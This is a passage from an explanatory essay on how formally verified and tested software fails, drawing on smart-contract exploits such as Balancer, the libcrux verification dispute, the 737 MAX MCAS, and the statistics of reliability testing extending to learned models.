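A delay in the DAO's code kept the attacker from moving the ether for about a month. In July 2016 most of Ethereum's node operators switched to altered software that transferred the ether to a new contract, from which members could claim refunds. No transaction under the existing rules could have done this. A minority refused to switch and continued the original blockchain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. A contract's rules therefore bind everyone only while node operators keep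 running the same software, although most of them switched only after weeks of argument over a theft large enough to make national news.

In general, nobody can edit a contract once it is on the blockchain. This prevents a dishonest developer from changing the rules after people have deposited money, but it also prevents an honest one from repairing a bug. Many projects get round this with a small permanent contract that forwards each request to the current version of the main one. Whoever holds an administrator's key can switch versions, which brings back discretion, and the upgrades themselves can introduce new failures. Rezaei and colleagues describe how the Nomad bridge lost $190 million because somebody supplied the wrong value during an upgrade, which made the contract accept every message as valid. Beyer reports that the share of auditors' findings that concern upgrades and initial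 settings rose from about 4% to about 11% as upgradeable designs spread.

### Balancer: two true theorems and a theft

Balancer is an exchange built from smart contracts. Each of its pools holds two or more tokens. Anyone can swap one token for another, and a formula sets the price from the pool's balances. People who deposit tokens receive shares in the pool. On November 3, 2025, attackers drained many pools in Balancer's second version. Trail of Bits, a security company that had reviewed Balancer's code, reported in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* that they took more than $100 million across nine blockchains. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security company OpenZeppelin, put the loss above $120 million, including losses from projects that had copied Balancer.

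Certora, a company that makes verification tools for contracts, had examined these pools in 2022. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists the two properties it proved:

- The sum of all users' shares is never more than the total number of shares the pool has on record.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's total assets.

These are solvency properties, which stop anyone from creating claims on the pool out of nothing. They do not restrict the price of a swap. Suppose a pool has 1,000 shares and assets worth $1,000, and a series of underpriced swaps removes $100 of value. Users still hold 1,000 shares, the pool still has 1,000 on record, and nobody has created new ones. Both theorems are still true, but the value of each share has fallen from $1.00 to $0.90.

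The underpricing came from rounding. Contracts calculate in whole numbers of very small units, and many tokens are divided into 10¹⁸ units. To compare different tokens, a Balancer pool multiplied each amount by a conversion factor and dropped any fraction. With a factor of 1.05, 9 units become 9.45, which the pool rounds down to 9, an error of about 5%. The dropped fraction is always less than one unit, so it makes no practical difference to large amounts.

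The direction of rounding decides who gains. When a user asked to withdraw a fixed amount of one token, the pool converted that amount, rounded it down, and used the result to calculate the payment. In the example, the user receives tokens worth 9.45 and pays for 9. If the pool had rounded up, the user would have paid for 10, and the other depositors would have kept the difference.

Balancer's programmers had considered this, and wrote in a code comment that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". Brener and colleagues explain that the comment was reasonable at the time. The factor then adjusted only for the number of decimal places, so there was no fraction to drop. In an early version of the comment, the programmers warned that this would change if somebody replaced the function that supplied the factor. From July 2021, Balancer added new types of pool that replaced this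 function with one that included an exchange rate.

The rounding flaw was harmless in a pool with normal balances, because a fraction of a unit is worth almost nothing. But the affected pools let users trade the pool's own shares within a group of swaps and settle what they owed at the end. The attackers used this to shrink a pool's balances temporarily, until swaps involved so few units that rounding removed several percent of the amount. In one transaction, the pool rounded 17.99 down to 17. Repeated errors of that size lowered the pool's calculated value and the price of its shares. Because the attackers owed shares to the pool, they could then settle for much less than they had taken out. Their profit depended on the percentage error, so rounding errors of less than one unit could cost millions of dollars.

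Certora names two properties that would have exposed the flaw:

- Swapping one token for another and back again never leaves a user with more than they started with.
- No action by a user reduces the value of a single share.

The share-value property fails at the first underpriced swap, because the pool gives up tokens worth 9.45 and receives 9, while the number of shares stays the same. The round-trip property can hold for one purchase and sale but fail over several. Suppose the rate stays at 1.05 and there are no fees. A user who buys 9 units and sells them back pays 9 and receives 9, because the pool rounds down both times. But a user who buys 9 units twenty times pays 180 for tokens worth 189, and can then sell all 180 units at once for 189. A proof about one purchase and one sale of the same size would not rule out this loss, so the property has to cover any combination of swaps, as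 Certora intends.

It would also have to cover the pool's actual arithmetic. Certora acknowledges that simplifying the price calculations made proofs easier but could hide small rounding errors. Even in Balancer's simpler third version, the full calculation was sometimes too complex for Certora's tool. The company proved a round-trip rule for a simplified pool and relied on additional tests elsewhere. Trail of Bits confirmed that the third version did not have the flaw.

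Human reviewers had come close to finding the flaw. In October 2021 Trail of Bits reported the rounding problem in a related type of pool, but gave it "undetermined severity" because it couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the problem. In September 2022 the company reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but the agreed scope excluded the library containing the price calculations. Four firms reviewed parts of Balancer's second version, but the flaw remained for four years.

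The Balancer code calculated a price its designers did not want, but a contract can also lose everything while working as designed. Rezaei and colleagues describe the lending service Euler Finance, which went from solvent to $197 million in deficit within four minutes in March 2023. The attacker combined a flash loan, a minor function that lacked a check, and a discount for people who take over failing loans. According to the review, the fault was in what the designers intended, which the code carried out correctly. A proof against the designers' own specification might well have succeeded.

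### Facts from outside the blockchain

A contract can check whether Ana signed a transaction, but it can't check whether her ship has arrived or what her house is worth, because all nodes must compute the same result, including a node that joins years later and replays the history. If a contract could fetch a price from a website, nodes that fetched it at different moments would receive different prices, calculate different balances and reject one another's blocks. Ethereum contracts therefore have no instruction for going online.

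A contract can read a fact from outside the blockchain only after somebody puts it into a transaction. A service that does this is called an oracle, or a price feed if it supplies prices. The contract can check that a report carries the right signature. It can also require reports from several sources and use the median, so that a single false report has little effect. It cannot check whether the reported price is true.

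Suppose a lending contract lets people borrow up to 75% of the value of the tokens they pledge. A borrower who pledges 10 tokens worth $100 each may borrow $750. If the borrower can briefly push the reported price up to $1,000 per token, the limit rises to $7,500. The borrower can then take the $7,500 and abandon tokens worth $1,000, even though the contract has enforced its 75% rule exactly.

Some contracts read prices from an exchange on the same blockchain instead of an outside service. All nodes then get the same price, but a large purchase can move it. Flash loans let anyone make a purchase that large. An average over the past hour is harder to manipulate, but it is out of date when the market really falls.

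Beyer attributes 43 thefts and $666 million in losses between January 2022 and March 2026 to price manipulation. Rezaei and colleagues studied 50 severe attacks, all of which involved at least one flaw in a contract, and traced 24% of them mainly to external dependencies. The security company SlowMist lists an October 2026 case that did not involve price manipulation. A lending pool treated a scheduled repayment as received when the date changed, which restored about $1 million of borrowing capacity, and the attacker borrowed the same sum a second time.

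Bridges between blockchains have a similar problem. A contract on one blockchain can't read another, so it often relies on a group of validators to sign a message when somebody locks tokens on the other chain. In March 2022, thieves who controlled five of the Ronin bridge's nine validator keys took $624 million.

### What has caused the losses

Beyer, of the security firm Oak Security, compared the faults that auditors find with the attacks that cost money. The audit data are 23,818 findings that 22 firms published between January 2022 and March 27, 2026. Software sorted them into about twenty categories by their titles and surrounding text, and a language model classified many of the rest. The attack data come from the archive of rekt.news, a site that documents thefts. Beyer removed frauds by a project's own developers and entries without a usable loss figure, which left 218 incidents,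 each with one main cause, and $7.76 billion in losses.

| Main cause | Incidents | Loss ($ million) | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | 45 | 1,894 | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | 12 | 1,511 | 19.5% |
| Access control | 30 | 994 | 12.8% |
| Price manipulation | 43 | 666 | 8.6% |
| Bridge exploits | 4 | 593 | 7.6% |
| Forged or reused signatures | 2 | 516 | 6.6% |
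| Logic errors | 37 | 298 | 3.8% |
| Arithmetic errors | 7 | 288 | 3.7% |
| Flash loans | 5 | 266 | 3.4% |
| Reentrancy | 14 | 256 | 3.3% |
| Compromised suppliers | 7 | 243 | 3.1% |
| Manipulated votes | 5 | 206 | 2.7% |

Seven incidents with other causes account for the remaining $33 million or so.

Stolen keys and deception together caused 43.9% of the losses. Beyer's headline figure of 49.6% includes compromised suppliers and manipulated votes, which also lie outside a contract's static code. Proofs about code most directly address logic errors, arithmetic errors and reentrancy, which account for about 11% of the losses. Some of the other categories mix faults in code with faults in how people set it up or used it.

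These shares depend heavily on a few very large thefts. The eight largest account for just over half of all losses. In the largest, attackers deceived employees of the exchange Bybit in February 2025 into approving a disguised change to the contract that held its reserves, and took over $1.4 billion. Auditors had reviewed the contract but not the screen on which employees approved transactions. Excluding Bybit would lower the 49.6% figure to about 38%. Beyer describes Ronin as a theft of keys, but the 2022 total for such causes is too small to include it. Including it would raise the figure to about 58%.

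In the audit findings, by contrast, logic errors, poor code quality and missing input checks make up 37.6% of the total, while stolen keys hardly appear. Beyer cautions that the two datasets describe different populations, since one covers faults in code submitted for audit and the other covers successful attacks on systems that may never have been audited. If an auditor finds a fault and a developer repairs it, it also never leads to a theft, so small losses from logic errors could partly reflect good auditing. About 48% of the incidents hit projects with at least one earlier audit, and most of the largest of these had causes that a code audit does not normally examine.

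Figures for 2026 follow the same pattern. In its *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026), the security company Hacken counted 67 incidents and $764 million in losses from April to June. Flaws in contracts accounted for 44 of the incidents but only about 11% of the losses, while compromised keys and signing systems accounted for 88.3% of the losses. One of the two largest thefts involved people who jointly controlled funds at the trading platform Drift, and the other involved a bridge at KelpDAO that relied on a single validator. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that 11 wallet breaches caused $207.6 million of the $268.2 million in losses that the security company CertiK recorded that month.

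On October 29, 2026, attackers stole $6.34 billion, more than all of these losses combined, from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's account. An engineer who had received a fake job offer downloaded an assignment containing malicious code. The attackers moved from that computer to two others, then to the tools that control Binance's wallets. They used stolen employee credentials to make an internal service sign the first transfers. US agencies blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it.

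The theft accounts for most of the year's losses. The bug-bounty company Immunefi counted $8.84 billion in losses through November, $7.3 billion of it from breaches of infrastructure and keys, according to Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026), a machine-written news report.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued the day after the theft, said the company had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. Donnelly (2026) concludes in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote. If so, the blockchains enforced the rule that every withdrawal needs a valid signature throughout the theft. The rule treats a signature that Binance's managers wanted the same as one that an intruder obtained from their computers.

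Discretion limited the damage. Much of the stolen money was in stablecoins, tokens that track the price of a currency such as the dollar, and their issuers commonly keep the power to freeze them. White (2026) reports in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* that issuers froze about $2.4 billion. By Donnelly's count, the attackers still held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody could freeze.

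## How verified systems still fail

When a verified system fails, the cause is usually a false assumption in its trusted base, not invalid reasoning in the proof. These assumptions fall into five groups, and a false assumption in any group could cause the insulin pump to fail.

| What the proof assumes | How the pump could fail |
|---|---|
| The unverified code around the proved part behaves as expected | The motor driver receives one command for 5 units and carries it out three times |
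| Somebody ran the checker on the whole proof | The build script skips the slowest proofs to save time |
| The specification matches what people want | The limit applies to a clock hour, so 20 units can arrive within two minutes |
| The machine and its surroundings match the model | Radiation changes the stored total from 8 to 0 |
| The mathematics behind the design is sound | Somebody finds a way to forge the signed commands that change the limit |

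### Code outside the proof

Verified programs usually reach the network and the disk through unverified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which each keep copies of the same data on several servers. The systems' developers had proved that their code correctly implemented the hard part, the protocol that keeps the copies consistent while machines crash and messages arrive late.

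In "An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols.

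One of Verdi's bugs could destroy data. Verdi's servers record operations in a log on disk. After every 1,000 operations, they save a complete copy of the data, called a snapshot, and empty the log. The shim layer erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. The proof assumed that saved data would survive a crash.

Another bug let a client send two commands in what looked like one. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but it didn't escape these characters when they appeared inside a client's data. A carefully written request could therefore make the servers run two commands and send two answers where the client expected one. After that, the answers no longer matched the requests. In the researchers' test, a request for the first of three stored values returned the second.

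Nine of the eleven shim bugs could crash or hang a server, which is serious in systems meant to keep a service running. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and the study found no bugs in its shim layer.

Verified programs also depend on code that their developers did not write. Every Lean program uses a runtime, a library that manages its memory and files. Kiran Gopinathan accidentally tested the runtime while looking for bugs in the Lean version of zlib, the one with the round-trip theorem (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes.me, 2026). He removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the work would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the program almost 106 million times on altered inputs. It found one memory error in the runtime and none in the verified code.

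To store n bytes, the Lean 4 runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra bytes for its own records. It computes the sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 2⁶⁴. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The sum then wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and tries to read 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. According to Gopinathan, every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this flaw. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) lists the fix, released on April 14, which makes the program report that it is out of memory instead.

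The other bug the agent found was in the part of the program that opens ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. That code didn't check the size stated in a file, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

### The dispute over libcrux

Gopinathan could see which files had theorems, but customers often rely on a product description instead. In 2026, two companies argued publicly about one such description.

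The company Cryspen developed libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. An older version of the library's product page described it as formally verified and therefore "safe to use and free of bugs". In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux could produce different keys from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. The fault was in unverified code for processors that lack a particular instruction.

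*On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, published on February 5, 2026, by Nadim Kobeissi's security consultancy, Symbolic Software, reported four more flaws in libcrux and a related library, all in unverified code. One concerned a 32-bit message counter that would return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, causing the encryption to reuse values that must never repeat. The code checked for this, but it compared the counter with a number too large for any 32-bit counter to reach. The consultancy's main charge was that Cryspen's marketing hid the difference between verified and unverified code. It also accused Cryspen of fixing the November fault without announcing it.

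Cryspen's chief research scientist replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He writes that Cryspen had verified many core modules of libcrux but not all of it, and that its code repository documents which modules are verified. One package page, Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.4*, does have a badge for components whose code is mostly unverified. Bhargavan describes libcrux as a young, pre-release library and advises people to talk to its developers before using it. He also takes personal responsibility for the November fault.

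Bhargavan argues that bugs in the unverified parts are normal and that the verified parts have done well. His evidence is HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated it from about 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years they found errors in its specifications twice, and users more often found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. He writes that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and he promises clearer documentation. On the same day, Cryspen (2026) published a security advisory listing repairs and crediting Kobeissi with reporting two of the problems.

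Symbolic Software objected that the reply left out four of the six known flaws, including the one in the message counter. It also addressed the claim about verified code in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which reports three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key.

One error in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM was in rounding. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328, and to save space it stores some of them in only a few bits. With four bits, a stored value y expands to y × 3,329/16, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor, here 8, then dividing and dropping the fraction. For y = 1, this gives (3,329 + 8)/16, or 208. The specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for the opposite operation, where the divisor is 3,329. It therefore expanded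 1 to 312 instead of 208, and 0 to 104 instead of 0.

The running code added the right number, so a checker that compared it with the specification would have rejected the proof and exposed the specification's error. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's build settings made the checker accept that proof without examining it. The second error, a missing conversion step in the specification of encryption, survived for the same reason. The third was a false statement, inside a proof, that certain 12-bit numbers (0 to 4,095) always fit in one bit. The settings skipped that proof because it was slow to check, and no automated run ever turned that check on.

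Bhargavan says in his post that Cryspen runs formal verification on every change to the code. That can be true of the proofs the settings included, but Cryspen claimed more in its documentation. An internal status file listed the module with the false statement as proved correct. The public description, Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), also listed this kind of code and the high-level algorithms as verified.

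Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports a bug in libcrux's implementation of ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. A program checking a signature must reject it if any of certain numbers is too large. In one version of ML-DSA, the limit is 130,994, and the format cannot express a number above 131,072. The libcrux code set the limit at 262,066, so this check never rejected a signature. A dishonest signer could have produced signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. Cryspen had verified the low-level arithmetic of ML-DSA but not the code that decides whether a signature is valid. It corrected the limit in March.

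The same post reports that a formal definition of multiplication in the ML-DSA proofs computed x × x instead of x × y. Symbolic Software calls every proof that depends on it unsound. The logical fault is serious, but its practical risk is harder to judge because the proofs never used the definition directly. They used unproved statements that described multiplication correctly, and the real processor instruction also multiplies correctly.

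By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had listed 13 flaws, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in part of Signal's encryption.

Bhargavan's claim is correct in a narrow sense, because in none of the published findings did running code give a wrong result despite a proof that a checker had fully examined. But the main criticism is also correct, because a customer who read the documentation would have believed that such proofs covered more of the library than they did. Cryspen has since changed its description. On its *libcrux* page, it describes the library as pre-release and distinguishes the code it generated from HACL\* from the code it verified directly in Rust.

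A bug in the tools can also leave a proof unchecked. IronFleet's build program read only the first message in the verifier's output, which gave the number of errors, and missed a second message that appeared if the component that searches for proofs had crashed. Fonseca and colleagues found that after such a crash, the build program approved any code, even code containing a false assertion. The copy of IronFleet they downloaded contained mismatched files that caused this crash.

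### A specification that permits the failure

IronFleet's specification also had a gap. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and a server that adds 1 to a counter for each request should ignore the second copy. IronFleet's code did so, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that applications could remove duplicates themselves. Programmers who expected the usual guarantee against duplicates would have had to discover the omission on their own.

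The Boeing 737 MAX had a far more serious gap. A function in its flight software, called MCAS, could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing added it because the new engines made the aircraft handle differently when the nose was high. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

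On October 29, 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

Boeing's requirement for MCAS, simplified, was that the software command the nose down when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the measured angle of attack is above a threshold. To prove formally that the program met this requirement, an engineer would have had to show that it reads the sensor, compares the reading with the threshold and sends the command, which is easy. On both flights that crashed, the measured angle was above the threshold, so MCAS was required to give the commands it gave. A verifier would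 have rejected a more cautious program that ignored the faulty sensor, because that program would have violated the requirement.

A better requirement would be that MCAS never pushes the nose down unless the aircraft's true angle is high. Nobody can prove this from the code alone, because the program only receives the sensor's reading. The engineer would have to add an assumption that the reading is always close to the true angle. A proof assistant would accept that assumption, but a reviewer who saw it written down might have asked what happens when a sensor breaks.

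Boeing's redesigned 737 MAX software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates MCAS only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer so that pilots can overcome it by pulling on the control column. A proof that the new version never acts on a false reading would still have to assume that the two sensors never fail in the same way at once.

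Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off, which compete for the pilots' attention. An assumption like this has to be tested in experiments with pilots.

### A world that departs from the model

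Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its shim layer used a common internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. In one test by Fonseca and colleagues, a client stored a question, a second client read it and stored a reply, and then the network repeated an old message that overwrote the question. A third client could then read the reply but not the question, which the theorem was supposed to rule out. Chapar's developers correctly replied that the guarantee holds whenever the network behaves as the proof assumes.

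The model can also leave out the machine's limits. Verdi crashed when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind and another tried to list what it had missed. The function that builds the list came from verified code and its logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. The function called itself once for every missing entry until it ran out of the memory reserved for such calls.

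Data may even change without any program changing it. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots, and at least 15 people went to hospital. On November 28, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft might need changes. Regulators ordered airlines to make the changes before the aircraft carried passengers again. Most aircraft needed only an earlier software version for one flight-control computer, but some needed new hardware. By December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the changes.

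A charged particle that passes through a memory chip can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Suppose the pump has delivered 8 units in the last hour. In binary, 8 is 1000, so a single changed bit can turn the recorded amount into 0. The program then allows another 10 units, and the patient receives 18 within the hour. The proof correctly showed that every step of the program preserves the invariant, but it did not cover changes to memory that the program did not make.

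Engineers can extend the model to include this event. The pump could keep three copies of the total, use the value that at least two of them share, and regularly correct the third. Engineers could then prove that the pump obeys its limit even if any one copy changes to any value between corrections. The proof would still assume that two copies never change in the same interval, but this is a much safer assumption. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in an interval, and the changes are independent, the chance that at least two change is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. Engineers can estimate the actual probability by exposing chips to radiation.

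### A mathematical assumption that fails

Cryptographic code can be correct, run on perfect hardware and still fail to keep a secret if the mathematics it relies on is weak. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies name no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies had expected to move to those standards in several years and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

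RSA, a widely used encryption method, shows how a proof can remain true after such a discovery, although the companies have not said whether their findings concern RSA. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but recovering 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes some searching. For numbers with hundreds of digits, no published method can recover the primes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A proof can show that RSA code encrypts and decrypts every message exactly as the standard prescribes. If somebody found a fast way to recover the primes, the code would still follow the standard and the proof would still be true, but an eavesdropper could read the messages.

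Proofs about secrecy need a further condition, such as that no attacker can recover the primes in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved such a condition for any public-key system, and a general proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Cryptographers accept these conditions because many capable people have tried to break them and failed. Anthropic and OpenAI write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". These failed attempts are the same grade of evidence as the 200 difficult tests of the pump, and a machine-checked proof of secrecy can be no more certain than the condition it assumes.

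The post-quantum standards include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two at the centre of the libcrux dispute. Moving to them replaces the weakened mathematical assumptions with others that nobody has proved. It also requires new code, with new boundaries between verified and unverified parts.

### How far the failures count against proofs

To see what proofs had prevented, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems that do similar work. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users and features. The protocol comparison is more informative, because a deliberate search found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems. Tests of the CompCert compiler and the Lean version of zlib also found errors only outside the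 proved parts.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute this record to redundancy. One programming mistake is enough to make ordinary software fail, but for a verified component to fail, the specification or the tools must also contain a mistake that hides the first. An error in the specification alone usually makes the proof fail, as the wrong rounding number in ML-KEM would have done if anyone had run the check. The protection is weakest when the same misunderstanding affects both the specification and the program, as it did with MCAS and the rounding in Balancer's pools.

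These cases narrow what a proof can be said to cover, but they give little reason to distrust the part it does cover. They also suggest where to look for the remaining bugs. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both, but the projects differed greatly in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they checked them automatically. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that target what surrounds the verified code. The tests repeat and reorder network messages, interrupt disk writes, remove features to see whether the proof still succeeds, and give the verifier incorrect programs that it should reject. They detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the three they miss is Verdi's memory crash, which appears only after a server has fallen half a million requests behind.

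## What testing can show about ordinary software and learned models

Most software has no proof of any kind, and neither do the most widely used learned models. The evidence for comparing them is therefore their test results and their history of failures in use.

### The rule of three

If a program fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials, so 100 passes in a row are only weak evidence that a program's failure rate is below 1%. The chance of passing 300 is about 5%.

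To turn a clean record into an upper bound, a tester finds the p at which the record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier figure for the insulin pump came from this rule, since 3,000 simulated days without a breach give an upper bound of about one day in 1,000.

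This bound's 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were at or above the bound, n trials without a failure would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe before testing. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The developer usually then repairs the program, and strictly speaking the repaired program is a new one with no test record.

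Under the rule, testing is a practical way to support modest reliability claims but not extreme ones. Aviation authorities require that a failure that could destroy an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years, and any change to the software would restart the count.

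Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They point out that software does not wear out. It is either right or wrong on any given input and starting state, and its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably. They also found an exception. A system that makes one decision a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could reach the aviation standard in about 16 days of testing. This exception doesn't help with flight-control computers, which handle ten or more inputs every second.

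Self-driving cars have a less strict safety target, but it is still hard to show by testing that they meet it. Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* that the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate gives 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

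In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by starting from the tester's beliefs. They showed that if the tester has no real opinion about the failure rate beforehand, a program that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another t. A tester who expects a million more hours after a thousand without failure must have expected about a million before the test began. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

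### Growth curves and spare versions

Engineers have tried to avoid such long tests by extrapolating. A program fails less often as they remove bugs, and the improvement may follow a trend. Butler and Finelli examined data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on 0.08% after six. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates suggests that the program would reach the aviation standard after 23 repairs. But each successive bug causes failures less often and so takes longer to find. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend held that far.

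Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the answer that most of the versions give. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, probably because the same cases are hard for everyone.

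Butler and Finelli add that nobody could confirm independence at the failure rates that matter. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no such failure, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the versions failed independently. The same difficulty arises when several language models check one another's answers, especially if their training data is similar.

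### How aviation certifies software

For airliner software, the industry relies on a standard called DO-178C rather than on 340,000 years of testing. The US body RTCA published the standard in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes it as ED-12C. It sorts software into levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At Level A, the developer has to meet 71 objectives, and for many of them someone other than the author has to check the work.

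The central demand is traceability. Links connect each aircraft requirement to software requirements, then to a design, lines of code and tests, and an auditor can follow them in both directions. A line of code without a requirement needs an explanation, as does a requirement without a test.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. Suppose the pump delivers a dose only if the dose fits within the limit, the tube is clear and the wearer has confirmed. Level A requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough. In one, all three conditions are true and the pump delivers. In each of the other three, a different condition is the only false one and the pump does not deliver. If the tests never reach some part of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has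 no purpose.

DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any level. It makes mistakes less likely and easier to find, and the main evidence that it works is a long record in which few airliner accidents have been traced to code that departed from its requirements. It gives much weaker protection against wrong requirements. Tests derived from Boeing's requirement for MCAS would have passed, and a proof would have succeeded, because the code met the requirement and the fault was in the requirement itself. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests.

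### How much of this carries over to learned models

Review, record-keeping and change control work for any kind of software, but requirements are harder to write for learned models. A developer usually trains a model because nobody can write down the rule for a task such as recognising a runway. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, quote the slogan "data is the new specification". Treating data this way shifts the work to collecting, cleaning and labelling examples. An auditor can trace a requirement to a set of images but not to particular parameters.

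Measuring which code the tests reached is also not useful for a neural network, because its program is mostly multiplications and additions, and a single image can exercise every line. Researchers have proposed counting how many of the network's internal units, or neurons, the tests activate. Bensalem and colleagues object that a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning, so the count may be unrelated to the property that matters. They also note that engineers can reasonably hope a small conventional program has no faults, but can't reasonably hope this of a learned model because its failures are so easy to find.

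Testing a learned model can give only statistical evidence about its errors. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error as the total probability, in real use, of the inputs it gets wrong. This is the same measure as the "probability of failure on demand" in an established safety standard. Part of this error comes from imperfect training and part from the limits of the chosen design. Another part comes from the examples, for instance when two people label the same picture differently, and more training on the same data cannot remove this part.

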